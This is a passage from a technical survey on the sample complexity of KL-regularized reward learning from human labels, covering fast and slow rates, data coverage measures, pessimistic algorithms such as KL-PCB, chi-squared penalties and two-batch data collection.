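To bring this down to ε, the learner needs at least the smaller of 0.0375/(βε) and 0.0056/ε² labels. In the fast regime, where the first term is smaller, this lower bound is within a factor of about 13 of the upper bound 1/(2βε) for the same two responses.

Without a KL penalty, misjudging a reward difference of about ε is enough to cause a loss of order ε, and detecting a difference that small takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. With the penalty, misjudging a difference of g causes a loss of only about g²/β, so a loss of ε requires a difference of about √(βε). When β > ε, this difference is larger than ε and so easier to detect. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the difference to detect is 0.01 instead of 0.001, which takes on the order of 10,000 labels instead of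 1,000,000.

Liu simulated this kind of two-choice problem, with one real decision followed by a long random stretch of rewards (a horizon of 40 steps). The simulation used four values of β and the least favourable of 13 reward differences. The gap shrank as 1/√n until n reached the predicted transition, at around 1/β² times a horizon factor, and as 1/n after that. It stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula for sample sizes from 100 to 30 million. As with the earlier simulation of two-armed bandits, the problem comes from the lower-bound proof, so the result does not carry over to language models.

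### More than two responses

The rate also depends on the number of responses per prompt, and this dependence does not appear in proofs that use only two. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies S prompts with A responses each, where the learner has a fixed dataset and assumes no relationship between the rewards of different responses. Up to logarithms and a coverage factor, the smallest achievable gap is SA/(βn) when β is above √(SA/n), and √(SA/n) when β is below it. So v in the law is SA, the number of unknown rewards.

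The lower-bound proofs need a different hard problem in each regime. Under strong regularization, the problem can have one prompt, A responses and a uniform reference policy. At least a constant fraction of the responses have a reward above or below 1/2 by about √(A/n), where n is the number of ratings. Each response receives about n/A ratings, too few to determine reliably whether its reward is above or below 1/2. The optimal regularized policy gives some probability to every response, so each wrong guess lowers the regularized objective by about 1/(βn), and the learner makes on the order of A wrong guesses.

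With weak regularization, the losses no longer accumulate in this way, because wrong guesses about responses the learner never picks don't increase its loss. The hard problem now has many responses tied for best and about twice as many that are slightly worse. The learner has to pick from the better group, and its loss is of order √(A/n).

These proofs leave out an intermediate range in which n is close to SA/β². Ji, Di and colleagues cover this range by noting that an algorithm can discard extra labels, so the smallest achievable gap cannot rise as n grows. That gap is of order β at both ends of the range, so it is also of order β in between.

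### When no labels are needed

Very strong regularization makes learning unnecessary. A developer who skips the whole procedure and keeps the reference policy has a gap of β·KL(π_ref‖π*), averaged over prompts. Inserting the formula for π* at one prompt gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{(r(x,a)-\bar r(x))/\beta}\Big],$$

where r̄(x) is the average reward under the reference policy. Hoeffding's lemma bounds exactly this kind of expression. If a random variable X lies in an interval of length L, then for every λ

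$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2L^2}{8}.$$

The reward lies in an interval of length 1, and λ is 1/β. The logarithm is thus at most 1/(8β²), and multiplying by β gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{1}{8\beta}.$$

The variance integral gives the same number. The planning oracle returns the reference policy when the estimated reward is zero everywhere, and the error of that estimate has a range of at most 1. Liu proves the multi-step version.

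If β is at least 1/(8ε), the reference policy is already ε-optimal and the sample complexity is zero. For ε = 0.01, this threshold is β = 12.5. The threshold is almost exact when the reference policy is equally likely to pick either of two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, since its gap at β = 12.5 is 0.009997. The optimal regularized policy then picks the better response only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy.

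For ε = 0.01, the number of labels does not depend on β as long as β is below about 0.01. Between 0.01 and 12.5 it falls in proportion to 1/β, and above 12.5 it is zero. A lower bound like Theorem 3.6 therefore has to restrict ε and β in some way, because otherwise it would imply that labels are needed for a problem that needs none. In the most favourable row of the table, where β = 1, the reference policy starts with a gap of at most 0.125, so the hundred labels go towards reducing a loss that was already small.

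### Fast rates without a penalty

A sample complexity of 1/ε is possible without a KL penalty. If reward differences as small as the estimation errors are rare, a learner can do better than 1/ε² on raw reward.

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for multi-step problems. They define the margin of a state as the difference in value between the best action and the next-best one, ignoring ties. (In RLHF the state would be a prompt and the action a response.) Their margin condition says that for some scale δ₀ and some exponent α

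$$\Pr\big(0<\text{margin}\le\delta\big)\le\Big(\frac{\delta}{\delta_0}\Big)^{\alpha}\quad\text{for all }\delta>0.$$

Every problem satisfies this condition with α = 0. A larger α means fewer small positive margins, and α = ∞ means no positive margin is smaller than δ₀.

Value estimates with errors of order 1/√n lead to a wrong choice mainly in states whose margin is itself at most of that order. By the condition, these states make up a fraction of about (1/(δ₀√n))^α of the total, and a wrong choice in one of them costs about 1/√n. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of order

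$$\delta_0^{-\alpha}\,n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}.$$

For α = 0 this is the slow rate. For α = 1 it is 1/(δ₀n), so reaching an expected loss of ε takes 1/(δ₀ε) samples. This is the formula for the KL penalty with β replaced by δ₀. The formulas match because averaging over prompts with many different reward differences smooths the kink in the unregularized value, as the penalty does at each prompt separately. For α = ∞ the expected loss falls exponentially in n.

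Hu and colleagues prove that α = 1 when the values are linear in features of the state and these features have a bounded density. With finitely many states, α is always infinite, though δ₀ may be tiny. They ran a simulation with two actions, a linear model and no penalty, using 64 to 512 samples and 70 runs at each sample size. The fitted slope of log loss against log n was −0.96, with a 75% confidence interval of ±0.08. So a slope near −1 in an experiment does not by itself show that a KL penalty is responsible.

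The number of samples needed can still depend on ε when there is a fixed gap between the best and second-best actions. For problems with finitely many states, *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) obtains a rate of 1/(ε·gap), provided that the data cover an optimal policy, and proves a lower bound with the same dependence on ε and the gap. The dependence on ε comes from rare states. If a state comes up with probability about ε, the dataset contains too little information about it, and a mistake there adds about ε to the overall loss. If every state and action that an optimal policy uses appears in the data with probability at least P, on the order of 1/(P·gap²) samples identify an optimal policy exactly, however small ε is. For linear models, *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*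 (2022) derives a loss of order (log K)/K from K samples, again under a minimum gap.

Leaving out factors for the horizon, the number of states and the coverage of the data, except for P, the results compare as follows:

| Objective | Assumption about the problem | Samples for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | none | 1/ε² |
| Raw reward | margin condition with α = 1 and scale δ₀ | 1/(δ₀ε) |
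| Raw reward | smallest difference between best and second-best action is at least "gap" | 1/(ε·gap) |
| Raw reward | the same, and the data contain everything an optimal policy uses with probability at least P | 1/(P·gap²) |
| KL-regularized | none | 1/(ε·max{ε, β}) |

Without regularization, the fast rates depend on the instance's smallest gap, which nobody knows before learning the rewards. If that gap is of order ε, then 1/(ε·gap) is of order 1/ε² again. The KL rate depends instead on β, which the developer chooses before collecting any labels.

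But when the reward gap is large, the regularized problem is slower to learn. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.1, the reference policy is uniform, β = 0.1, and the ratings again have standard deviation 1. With 1,000 labels, the regularized learner has an expected loss of about 0.004 on the regularized objective, and a greedy learner has an expected loss of about 0.006 in raw reward. With 10,000 labels, these losses fall to 0.0004 and 0.00000003. The greedy learner only has to identify the better response, and 10,000 labels are almost certainly enough for that. The regularized learner has to pick the better response exactly 73% of the time, and its estimate of that percentage improves only at the usual statistical rate.

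## Which responses must a fixed dataset cover?

In the law $n\approx v/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$, $v$ includes a factor for how well the data cover the relevant responses. This factor can matter more than the difference between the two rates. In the offline results below, the reference policy generated the data. If the optimal policy often picks a response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 tries, a dataset of 10,000 labels will contain that response about once, whatever the KL penalty. An offline learner has to work with that dataset because it cannot collect more labels.

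### Two measures of coverage

The simpler measure compares probabilities. For a policy π, let

$$C(\pi)=\sup_{x,a}\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}.$$

If C(π) = 10, no response is more than ten times as common under π as in the data. All-policy concentrability is the largest value of C(π) over the policies the learner might output. Single-policy concentrability is $C^*=C(\pi^*)$, the value for the optimal regularized policy.

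Density ratios ignore generalization. A learner may know the reward of a response it has never seen, because the reward class ties it to responses that it has seen often. The error-based measure takes this into account:

$$D^2(x,a)=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal R}\frac{\big(g(x,a)-h(x,a)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d_0,\,a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g(x',a')-h(x',a'))^2\big]}.$$

If two candidate reward functions have a mean squared difference of s on the data, their squared difference at (x, a) is at most D²(x, a)·s. The all-policy version is the largest D²(x, a) over all prompts and responses. The single-policy version, $D_*^2$, is the average of D²(x, a) with responses drawn from π*.

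D² has a simple form in two cases. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D²(x, a) is one divided by the probability of the pair (x, a) in the data. For linear rewards, it is $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$, where φ is the feature vector of the pair and Σ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. For neural reward models, Zhao, Ji and colleagues point to heuristic approximations of D².

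Suppose there is one prompt, β = 0.1, and the reference policy produces three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. Their rewards are unrelated. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the optimal policy almost always picks the first response, which is common in the data. If the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1, it picks the third response, which is rare in the data, 75% of the time. The table gives both cases and two more.

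| Example (β = 0.1) | C, all policies | C, π* only | D², all policies | D², π* only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare response is the worst | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| The rare response is the best | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 rare responses, all equally good | 2,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear rewards, rare response related to common ones | 149 | 75 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

In the third row, the reference policy produces one common response 95% of the time and each of 100 rare ones 0.05% of the time. The rare responses have reward 1 and the common one about 0.71, so π* picks a rare response half the time. No response is more than ten times as common under π* as in the data, so C* is only 10. But the learner has to estimate 100 unrelated rewards, each from one label in 2,000, and $D_*^2$ is 1,000. In Ji, Di and colleagues' version of this example, with S prompts and A rare responses, $D_*^2$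 is at least SAC*.

The fourth row adapts an example by Zhao, Ji and colleagues and halves the rewards so that none exceeds 1. Three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and rewards 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The third response is rare in the data, but its reward is the sum of the other two, so the learner can infer it from labels on the common responses. C* is about 75 and grows without limit as β falls, while $D_*^2$ stays below a constant. So neither measure bounds the other up to constants. If the rewards are unrelated, $D_*^2$ is at most SAC*, and the third row shows that the factor SA can actually arise.

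The KL penalty itself limits density ratios. By the formula for the optimal policy,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}=\frac{e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\le e^{1/\beta},$$

since rewards are at most 1 and Z(x) is at least 1. The limit is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. At β = 1, density-ratio coverage is thus good whatever the rewards are, while at β = 0.01 the limit says almost nothing. Error-based coverage behaves differently. With unrelated rewards, $D_*^2$ approaches SA as β grows, since π* approaches the reference policy and the learner still has SA rewards to estimate.

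### Overestimates of rare responses

The variance integral expresses the suboptimality gap as an average of Var(Δ) under policies $\pi_t$ that lie between π* and the learned policy π̂. If the learner simply fits the rewards by least squares, these policies may give high probability to responses that are rare both in the data and under π*.

Suppose the reference policy produces a standard response 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, and β = 0.1. The standard response has reward 0.5 and the rare one has reward 0, so π* picks the rare one 0.007% of the time. With 100 labels, there is a 37% chance that none falls on the rare response. In that case, if the rare response's reward is unrelated to the standard one's, the data give no information about it, and least squares may estimate it as 1.

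With this estimate, the learned policy picks the rare response 60% of the time, and its gap is 0.51. The average of Δ² under π* is tiny, because π* almost never picks that response. Dividing this average by 2β gives 0.0003, which is more than a thousand times smaller than the actual gap and so cannot be an upper bound on it. Coverage of π* alone therefore does not guarantee a small gap for the plain least-squares learner. The 2024 analysis by Zhao, Ye and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming all-policy coverage, which gives a sample complexity of order $D^2\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ with the all-policy D².

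Underestimating a reward does less harm than overestimating it. Suppose the rare response has reward 1 and the learner estimates 0. The learned policy hardly ever picks it, while π* would pick it 60% of the time, and the gap is 0.09. The learned policy misses a good response but doesn't move most of its probability to a bad one. An error on a response that π* often picks also raises the average of Δ² under π*. This suggests using reward estimates that err only on the low side.

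### KL-PCB

Zhao, Ji and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, KL-PCB, short for KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits. It fits a reward function $\bar r$ by least squares, computes an uncertainty bonus

$$\Gamma(x,a)=b\,D(x,a),\qquad b^2\approx\frac{43\log(2N/\delta)}{n},$$

and subtracts the bonus to obtain $\hat r=\bar r-\Gamma$. It then returns the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, as before.

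As shown earlier, the mean squared error of $\bar r$ on the data distribution is at most b² with probability at least 1 − δ. When this holds, the squared error at any (x, a) is at most D²(x, a)b², by the definition of D². The bonus Γ therefore bounds the error of $\bar r$ everywhere, so Δ = $\hat r$ − r lies between −2Γ and 0.

The proof now needs to replace the intermediate policies by π*. Fix a prompt and let $G(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2]$. Differentiating the formula for $\pi_t$ gives

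$$G'(t)=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^3]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta]\Big).$$

For any random variable X that is never positive,

$$\mathbb{E}[X^3]\le\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[X].$$

With Y = −X, the claim becomes E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]E[Y] for nonnegative Y. This holds because E[Y³] ≥ (E[Y²])^{3/2} and (E[Y²])^{1/2} ≥ E[Y], both by Jensen's inequality. Hence G never increases, so it is largest at t = 0, where the policy is π*.

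As t grows, the policy moves probability away from the responses whose rewards the learner underestimates most, so the mean squared error under the policy falls. When the learner overestimates rewards, the policy moves probability towards the responses with the largest errors and the mean squared error rises, as in the example with the rare response.

Since a variance is at most the mean square, the variance integral now gives

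$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta^2]\le\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma^2]\approx\frac{86\,D_*^2\log(2N/\delta)}{\beta n},$$

averaged over prompts. (Zhao, Ji and colleagues use the mean-value lemma and get twice this constant.) The sample complexity is therefore of order

$$\frac{D_*^2\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

for small enough ε, up to logarithms. Earlier offline bounds had either the 1/ε rate with all-policy coverage or the 1/ε² rate with single-policy coverage.

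The proof has to replace the variance with the mean square because the derivative of $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)$ is the third central moment of Δ divided by β, which can be positive even if Δ is never positive. The replacement looks wasteful, since a constant error in all responses to a prompt raises the mean square but causes no loss.

Pessimism was standard in offline reinforcement learning long before KL-PCB. The usual proof bounds the gap by the average of r − $\hat r$ under π*, which is of the order of the bonus and shrinks only as 1/√n. The proof for KL-PCB bounds the gap by the average squared bonus, which shrinks as 1/n.

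### How much coverage is necessary?

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that the coverage factor multiplies the rate. Let β be below 0.36 and C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)). Then for any algorithm there is a KL-regularized bandit with C* ≤ C on which the algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$C\,\log N\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

labels, for small enough ε. An earlier lower bound, in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, required only on the order of C labels, with no product of C and 1/ε.

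The hard problem has S prompts with two responses each. The reference policy produces the rare response with probability 1/C and the common one with probability 1 − 1/C. The common response has reward 1/2 − β log(C − 1), and the rare one has reward 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, with an independent unknown sign for each prompt. The reward advantage of β log(C − 1) cancels the rarity, so π* picks the rare response with probability σ(δ/β) or σ(−δ/β). The learner's losses under the two signs add up to at least 2β log cosh(δ/2β), the same function as in the two-hypothesis argument. But of the n/S labels at each prompt, only n/(SC) are for the rare response, and the others give no information about the sign. The number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of C.

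The restriction on C keeps the common response's reward above 1/4. At β = 0.1, the theorem covers values of C up to about 12. C* never exceeds exp(1/β), so some upper limit on C is unavoidable.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues conclude that single-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient for the fast rate, but their bounds use different measures of coverage. The upper bound contains $D_*^2$ and the lower bound contains C. On the linear example above, $D_*^2$ is 3 and C* is 75, so KL-PCB can need fewer labels than the lower bound with C = 75 would suggest. This is consistent with the lower bound, which holds for the hardest problem with a given C, because the linear example is an easy one. On problems with many unrelated rewards, the upper bound can instead be larger than the lower bound. There $D_*^2$ can be of order SAC and log N is roughly SA, which makes the upper bound of order S²A²C/(βε).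 The lower bound uses a reward class with a logarithmic size of only S and is of order SC/(βε).

### Closing the mismatch for finite problems

For S prompts and A responses with unrelated rewards, Ji, Di and colleagues remove this difference up to logarithms. Their version of KL-PCB gives each response its own bonus

$$b(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{4\log(2SA/\delta)}{N(x,a)}},$$

where N(x, a) is the number of labels for that response. The original bonus has to allow for errors anywhere in the reward class, so it contains a factor of log N. The new one only has to allow for the noise in a single average.

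The moment inequality applies as before, and the gap is at most of the order of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b^2]/\beta$. Since N(x, a) is about $n\,d_0(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$, the probabilities of the prompts cancel, leaving

$$\frac{1}{\beta n}\sum_{x,a}\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\le\frac{SAC}{\beta n}.$$

When the penalty is weak, the linear bound $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-\hat r]$ is better, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to order √(SAC/n). The same algorithm achieves both bounds, and Ji, Di and colleagues prove matching lower bounds. Up to logarithms, the smallest achievable gap is therefore the one given earlier, with SAC in place of SA:

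$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\ \text{ if }\ \beta\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\ \text{ if }\ \beta\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}.$$

This bound is the law with v = SAC. In the example with 100 rare responses and one common one, C is 10 and SAC is about 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound gives about a million labels for a gap of 0.01 at β = 0.1, while the original bound gives about a hundred million.

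The weak-regularization bound is consistent with the known result for raw reward, where the smallest achievable loss is of order √(SC/n), without the factor A. The two problems treat ties differently, which changes the coverage number C. Suppose the data contain 300 responses equally often and 100 of them are tied for best. With no penalty, a policy that always picks one of the 100 is optimal, and its density ratio is 300. With a tiny KL penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over all 100, and its density ratio is 3. The raw-reward formula gives √(300/n) and the weak-regularization formula gives √(900/n), which are of the same order. The regularized problem isn't harder in this example, because the factor A offsets a coverage number that is a hundred times smaller.

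Ji, Di and colleagues leave the question open for linear rewards and general reward classes, where the upper bound still contains $D_*^2\log N$ and the lower bound contains $C\log N$.

### Other penalties and their data requirements

KL divergence belongs to a family of penalties, the f-divergences, which have the form

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(z_a)\big],\qquad z_a=\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)},$$

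with a convex function f. Other choices of f change which policy's errors enter the gap. The second derivative of the penalty with respect to π(a|x) is $\beta f''(z_a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$. Small errors in the reward move the policy in inverse proportion to this curvature, so the gap at a prompt is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_a w(a)\,\Delta(a)^2,\qquad w(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{f''(z_a)},$$

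where $z_a$ belongs to some intermediate policy $\pi_t$. For three common penalties the weights are:

| Penalty | f(z) | Weight on Δ(a)² |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | z log z | $\pi_t(a)$ |
| χ² divergence | (z − 1)²/2 | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ |
| Forward KL divergence | −log z | $\pi_t(a)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ |

With a χ² penalty, the intermediate policy drops out. The weights are the probabilities with which the reference policy generated the data, and least squares controls exactly this average. More generally, if f″ is at least α everywhere, the weights are at most $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\alpha$. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that

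$$n\approx\frac{\log N}{\alpha\beta\varepsilon}$$

labels are then enough, with no coverage factor and no bonus, and that some penalties of this kind require as many. KL divergence doesn't qualify, because f″(z) = 1/z tends to zero as the density ratio grows.

A χ² penalty defines a different optimal policy, one that makes little use of rare responses, so it does not necessarily make the same task easier. In the example with a rare response of reward 1 and probability 1%, a standard response of reward 0.5, and β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum picks the rare response 60% of the time, while the χ²-regularized optimum picks it 6% of the time. A learner with the χ² objective needs less information about the rare response because it would hardly use it.

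Forward KL divergence swaps the two policies, so the penalty is β·KL(π_ref‖π). It becomes infinite if the learned policy assigns zero probability to any response that the reference policy produces. Its weights, $\pi_t(a)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$, emphasize poorly covered responses even more than the weights of ordinary KL do. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pessimistic learner still reaches the 1/ε rate when the data cover only the optimal policy for this objective.

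The moment inequality is no help here. When the authors differentiate the corresponding expression along the path from the true reward to the estimate, they get a weighted third moment that can have either sign even if Δ is never positive. Their proof instead compares π̂ and π* directly. With $y_a=1-\hat\pi(a)/\pi^*(a)$, the gap at a prompt is exactly

$$\beta\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big[-y_a-\log(1-y_a)\big].$$

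Because π̂ is optimal for the estimated reward, the gap is also at most $\sum_a\pi^*(a)\,|\Delta(a)|\,y_a$. The proof doubles this second bound and splits each product into a function of $y_a$ and a function of Δ(a). The functions of $y_a$ add up to the gap itself, so one copy of the gap cancels. What remains is

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\,\Delta(a)^2.$$

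The last step uses the inequality z − log(1 + z) ≤ z²/2, which holds for z ≥ 0 and fails for negative z. Pessimism is used here to make Δ ≤ 0, since z has the opposite sign to Δ.

The resulting sample complexity is of order SAC²/(βε) for finite problems and $C D_*^2\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for general reward classes, where C and $D_*^2$ now refer to the optimum under forward KL. The lower bound is of order SA/(βε) and uses a uniform reference policy, so the correct power of C is unknown.

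### Simulations with good and poor coverage

In the two-armed simulations described earlier, Zhao, Ji and colleagues also tried a χ² penalty, and the fitted slopes were again close to −1. When they repeated the runs with different reference policies, worse coverage raised the gap under KL but made no visible difference under χ². They also increased n while holding αn fixed at 2¹⁵, and the gap stayed level, as it should if it is proportional to 1/(αn).

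A second simulation used 100 responses with random unit feature vectors in 20 dimensions and a linear reward. The first dataset came from a uniform reference policy. The second came from a policy that picked uniformly from all responses 10% of the time and from the four worst otherwise. The third came from a policy that picked uniformly from all responses 5% of the time and from the twenty worst otherwise. A good response was thus ten times rarer in the second dataset than in the first, and twenty times rarer in the third. Under KL, the curves for the three datasets stayed apart by a steady margin. Under χ², they nearly coincided at large sample sizes. This is the clearest evidence of the three experiments, because coverage varied widely and only the KL results depended on it at large sample sizes.

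The third experiment used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image was a prompt, and the ten digits were the possible responses. The features combined the output of a trained image classifier with the chosen digit, giving 100 dimensions. One reference policy chose digits uniformly at random, and the other did so half the time and answered "0" the other half. Under KL regularization, the second policy gave clearly worse results with few labels, but the difference disappeared as the sample grew. Under χ² regularization, it disappeared at a smaller sample size.

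Zhao, Ji and colleagues count the MNIST results as support for the theory, but the test is weak. The second policy gives every digit at least half the probability it has under the first, so C* can at most double. With a coverage factor, the two KL curves should also stay a constant distance apart on a logarithmic scale instead of merging. None of the experiments involved a language model.

### Is KL too weak a penalty?

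Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, come to a conclusion that seems to conflict with all this. They argue that KL regularization is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward estimate, and they recommend adding a χ² penalty. Their measure of success is raw reward. They also use a third coverage number, the average density ratio

$$C_1(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\Big],$$

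averaged over prompts, which is at most C(π) and equals one plus twice the χ² divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |Δ| under any policy π is at most

$$\sqrt{C_1(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}.$$

The χ² divergence thus limits how much the reward error can grow when the learner moves from the data to a new policy, and a χ² penalty discourages policies that allow large growth. KL divergence does not limit this growth, because it can be small while $C_1$ is large. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that a χ² plus KL penalty keeps the density ratios of the optimal policy below order 1 + 1/β, while under KL alone they can reach order exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, these two expressions equal 11 and about 22,000.

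Their algorithm, χPO, modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that fits the policy to preference labels without training a separate reward model. DPO uses log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward, and χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Leaving out factors for the reward scale, they prove that the raw reward of χPO falls short of that of any comparison policy π by at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_1(\pi)\,L}{n}}+\beta\,C_1(\pi)+\frac{L}{\beta n},$$

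where L is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. With the best β, on the order of $C_1(\pi)L/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough. This is the slow rate, as one would expect for raw reward.

An example with four responses and n comparisons illustrates the weakness of KL. Half of the time, the reference policy produces a standard response with reward 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The fourth response has reward 0 and the remaining probability. For n = 100, there is a 13% chance that the data contain neither rare response, and the learner may then guess wrong.

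With β = 0.1 and the wrong guess, DPO picks the bad rare response 60% of the time. Its expected raw reward is 0.20, compared with 0.5 for always giving the standard response. Huang and colleagues prove that after such a guess, the shortfall is at least about a quarter for every β up to 1/(2 log n), however large n is. A larger β would help in this example, because the shortfall at β = 1/log n is only of order 1/√n. To rule out every β, they use a more elaborate construction.

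This learner also does poorly under the KL-regularized objective. Its suboptimality gap is 0.60 because it puts most of its probability on a response that π* almost never picks. KL-PCB would do much better with the same data. Its bonus for the two rare responses would exceed the full range of rewards, so it would almost always give the standard response. Its raw reward would be about 0.497 and its gap 0.09. In KL-PCB, the bonus protects against poor coverage, and the KL penalty makes the gap quadratic in the remaining errors. The fast-rate results therefore don't show that a KL penalty protects against poor coverage.

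The two theories also require coverage of different policies. The χPO guarantee holds against any comparison policy, including the one that always gives the standard response, for which $C_1$ is 2. The KL-PCB bound depends on coverage of π*. At β = 0.1, π* gives the good rare response 60% of the time and has a density ratio of 119, so the bound is vacuous with only 100 comparisons.

The claim that χ² penalties need no coverage fits with the factor $C_1$ in the guarantee for χPO too. Suppose a learner with ratings comes within ε of the optimum of the χ²-regularized objective, which takes on the order of log N/(βε) labels. Compared with a policy π, its raw reward can be lower by ε plus the penalty that π would incur, which is less than $\beta C_1(\pi)/2$. To keep this second part below ε as well, the learner needs β of order $\varepsilon/C_1(\pi)$. Substituting that into log N/(βε) gives

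$$\frac{C_1(\pi)\log N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

the same dependence on coverage and ε as for χPO. The coverage factor is missing from the χ²-regularized problem only because β is fixed there, and it returns, together with the slow rate, once the learner has to choose β small enough to compete on raw reward.

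## What changes when the learner collects its own data?

With a fixed dataset, coverage multiplies the 1/(βε) rate, so when a response is rare in the data, every further gain in accuracy requires more samples. Developers can often reduce the number of samples needed by asking people to label new responses from a partly trained model, which produces the relevant responses more often than the reference policy does. Under a KL penalty, one extra batch of these labels removes the coverage factor from the term that depends on ε.

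### Two batches of labels

Zhao and colleagues prove this for a two-stage algorithm. The learner first collects ratings of m responses sampled from the reference policy, fits a reward function $\hat r_0$ by least squares, and computes an intermediate policy $\hat\pi_0$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r_0/\beta}$. It then collects ratings of n responses sampled from $\hat\pi_0$, fits a new reward function $\hat r$ to all m + n ratings, and returns the optimal regularized policy for $\hat r$.

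The first batch has to bring every reward error below β. After m labels, the mean squared error under the reference policy is of order (log N)/m, so the squared error at any single response is at most of order D²(log N)/m, where D² is the all-policy coverage number. This falls below β² once

$$m\approx\frac{D^2\log N}{\beta^2}.$$

The final estimate $\hat r$ also uses these labels, so its errors are below β too.

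Now take any reward function f on the path from the true reward r to $\hat r$. It differs from $\hat r_0$ by at most 2β at every response. The policy $\pi_f$ that is optimal for f therefore satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_f(a|x)}{\hat\pi_0(a|x)}=e^{(f-\hat r_0)/\beta}\cdot\frac{Z_{\hat r_0}(x)}{Z_f(x)}\le e^2\cdot e^2=e^4\approx 55,$$

where the Z's are the normalizing sums. So the intermediate policy covers the optimal policy, the learned policy and everything between them, up to a constant that has nothing to do with the reference policy. The gap is then at most $e^4/\beta$ times the mean squared error under $\hat\pi_0$, and least squares on the second batch makes that error of order (log N)/n. The second batch needs only $n\approx\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels, and the total is

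$$\Big(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\Big)\log N.$$

Coverage appears in a separate term because it affects only the number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of β, and β does not depend on ε. This argument requires the KL penalty, because without it, two reward functions that differ only slightly can have completely different optimal policies when two responses have nearly equal rewards.

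The earlier examples with three responses, where the rare response was either the best or the worst, had D² = 100 at β = 0.1. Leaving out log N and constants, the bounds for these values are:

| Target gap ε | One batch from the reference policy | Two batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

A pessimistic algorithm can do as well with a fixed dataset if the data cover the optimal policy. In the earlier example, $D_*^2$ was 2 when the rare response was the worst one, and KL-PCB's bound at ε = 0.001 is also 20,000 samples. The bound rises to 750,000 when the rare response is the best one, because $D_*^2$ is then 75, so the second batch helps much more in that case.

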